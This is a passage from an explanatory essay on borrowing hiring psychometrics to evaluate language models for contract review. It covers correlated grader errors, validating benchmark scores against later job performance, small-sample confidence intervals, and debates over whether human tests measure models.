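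Adding more models as graders may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or a base architecture. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found the same tendency in small models making rough numerical estimates. The correlation between different models' errors on the same questions was about 0.4 to 0.8, and it was not noticeably higher within a model family. So a grader from another developer is a sensible precaution, but it may still share the candidate's mistake.

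### Comparing test scores with later work

The manufacturer won't know whether its assessment works until it compares the scores with later performance. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) observes that developers of AI benchmarks rarely make this comparison, although people treat the scores as a guide to how useful a model will be.

The comparison needs a criterion, such as the share of serious problems that a model finds in new contracts over six months. The people judging this should not know the test scores, since knowing them inflated the validity estimates for some early work-sample tests of people. The manufacturer should also record problems discovered only after signing, because the model and the lawyers may both have missed them.

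Range restriction builds up when employers screen applicants through several hurdles. *Criterion-Related Validity in Multiple-Hurdle Designs* (Mendoza, Bard and colleagues, 2004) developed statistical corrections for it. With models, a company can largely avoid the problem by also running the rejected models on the same new contracts and scoring their reports without using them in its work. This takes extra computing and some of the lawyers' time.

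The number of models is harder to increase. Suppose the manufacturer tests 20 models and finds a correlation of 0.42 between test scores and later performance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.73, so the test could be anywhere from useless to far better than any single method employers use. With 100 models the interval would still run from 0.24 to 0.57, and few companies have a reason to try 100 models on their contracts.

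Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat every model as an independent case. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so if one of them does better at work than its test score suggests, the others probably will too. If the 20 models came from six families and the members of each family were practically identical, there would effectively be six cases, and the interval would run from −0.59 to 0.92. The correct width is presumably somewhere between these extremes. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated their intervals.

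In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) report one of the few validation studies of this kind. They gave 23 models from six families four well-known tests of common sense and eight other tasks that should require it, such as working out what a character falsely believes or spotting an impossible sequence of physical events. The test scores consistently predicted performance on those two tasks, but predicted the other six much less reliably. On average, a model's rank shifted by six places between a test and a task, and the top three models on a test usually included at most about one of the top three on a task.

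The researchers then controlled for model size, family and scores on tests that don't involve common sense. No correlation remained statistically significant, although with 23 models only a very strong one would have. They also predicted each family's results from those of the other five, which is closer to what a buyer of a new model has to do. Adding the common-sense scores clearly improved these predictions for the same two tasks. Repairing faulty questions didn't make the tests better predictors. The eight tasks were themselves short tests, one with only 31 questions, so the study provides little evidence about performance in real jobs.

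Sackett and colleagues advise employers to look for earlier studies of similar jobs, and they point to methods that combine the average from past research with an employer's own data. These methods help when the employer has little data, but for language models there is hardly any past research to average.

A company with few models can make a narrower check of whether one model does as well on the job as it did in the test. Suppose a model found 90% of the serious problems in the work sample but only 42 of 60, or 70%, in the new contracts. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Either the old contracts were easier, or the model worked differently during the test. The manufacturer can make this comparison because it needs many contracts but only one model. However, it doesn't show whether a model with a higher test score would do better on the job.

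A new version of the model can make the results out of date. The trial alone might take three months, and the developer may release a replacement before it ends. The manufacturer should keep using the version it tested for as long as the developer offers it, and repeat the screening and the work sample before switching. The second round costs less because the contracts and the scoring already exist. The job analysis will last longer than the results because, as Prunty and colleagues point out, the demands of a job change much more slowly than AI models do.

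### Whether tests for people can measure models

Some researchers think that borrowing tests from psychology is a mistake from the start. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measure of the human trait. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

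Their argument depends on how psychologists build a test. They choose questions, give them to a sample from a particular population, and keep those that vary with the trait in that population. In the simplest version, a person's score on question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ·ξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the person's level of the trait, αᵢ is a constant for the question, εᵢ is noise, and λᵢ is how strongly the question reflects the trait. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if members of both groups with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer. Without it, equal scores can mean different things.

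For example, a law student who can define "indemnity" has probably read some contracts, so a question asking for the definition may have a high λ as a test of contract skill in people. Its λ is probably close to zero among models, because nearly all of them can define the word.

Sühr and colleagues add that it is unclear what population a test for models should be calibrated on. When they wrote, one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals. They accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking. When researchers rebuilt two well-known image tests with new pictures, models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. But they caution that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data.

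The objection is strong against personality profiles, IQ scores and claims that a model "passed the bar exam", if people interpret these as they would for a person. It also rules out assuming that a structured interview has a validity of 0.42 for models just because it does for job applicants. It is much weaker against the contracts assessment, because counting how many known problems a model finds doesn't require a theory of its mind, and describing a clause that doesn't exist is an error whether a person or a model does it.

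Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) take a similar position in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*. They also warn against giving human tests to models. For instance, fast thinking is associated with intelligence in people, but smaller language models are usually faster than larger ones. They want to borrow the procedure, which is to identify the abilities that explain models' performance, write questions that measure them, and check that the results are consistent and predict something that matters. On this view, the test designs carry over from people to models, but the human norms don't. Sühr and colleagues, who want new tests for AI built on the same principles, would probably agree with most of this.

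Wang and colleagues go further and suggest that a model with the right underlying abilities could be trusted as a medical assistant without tests on specific tasks. Hiring research gives little support for this, since tests of general abilities predict job performance less well than samples of the job do. Wang and colleagues' best argument is that users give models tasks that nobody foresaw, which no one can sample in advance.

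In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to find out which abilities existing AI tests measure by applying psychologists' statistical models of human abilities to results from a public leaderboard. The main "ability" found was largely a stand-in for model size. The standard method does not account for size because human test-takers have no equivalent. Kearns built a version in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores. It fitted the data better, and it predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately than a rival method from computer science.

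Desai and colleagues applied another principle from psychology, that tests of the same thing should agree more than tests of different things. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks failed this check because the two types agreed with each other about as well as benchmarks of the same type did. A popular social bias test ranked models more like a reasoning test did than like other bias tests did. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong because of bias or poor reasoning.

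These two studies answer part of the objection. They use tools developed for people to find out what tests measure in models, without assuming that the tests measure the same things in both. But they compare benchmarks only with other benchmarks, so they can't show that any benchmark predicts useful work.

Prunty and colleagues try to connect tests to jobs. They compare a model to a high jumper. An athlete's 85% success rate is hard to interpret without the heights, but an athlete who can clear two metres will predictably fail at three. They had two language models rate about 19,500 benchmark questions on how much each requires abilities such as memory, planning and social understanding. They then estimated each system's level on eight combined abilities from the questions it got right and wrong. Separately, 410 employees divided 100 points among the abilities that mattered most for each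 of their main activities.

The team profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable for all 18 work activities, from coding to building rapport, and the order of the other five changed little from one activity to the next. Employees had given most activities similar weights, so the job profiles made little difference to the choice of model. The profiles may be more useful for deciding which tasks to give a model than which model to buy.

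Prunty and colleagues tested their method on simulated systems whose abilities they had set themselves, and the method recovered those abilities well. They have not yet compared its scores with performance at work. They describe the scores as a way to find promising candidates for a pilot, much as an aptitude test can shortlist applicants who must still complete a probationary period. The manufacturer could use such a profile to decide which ten models to screen, but it would still have to watch the winner review real contracts.
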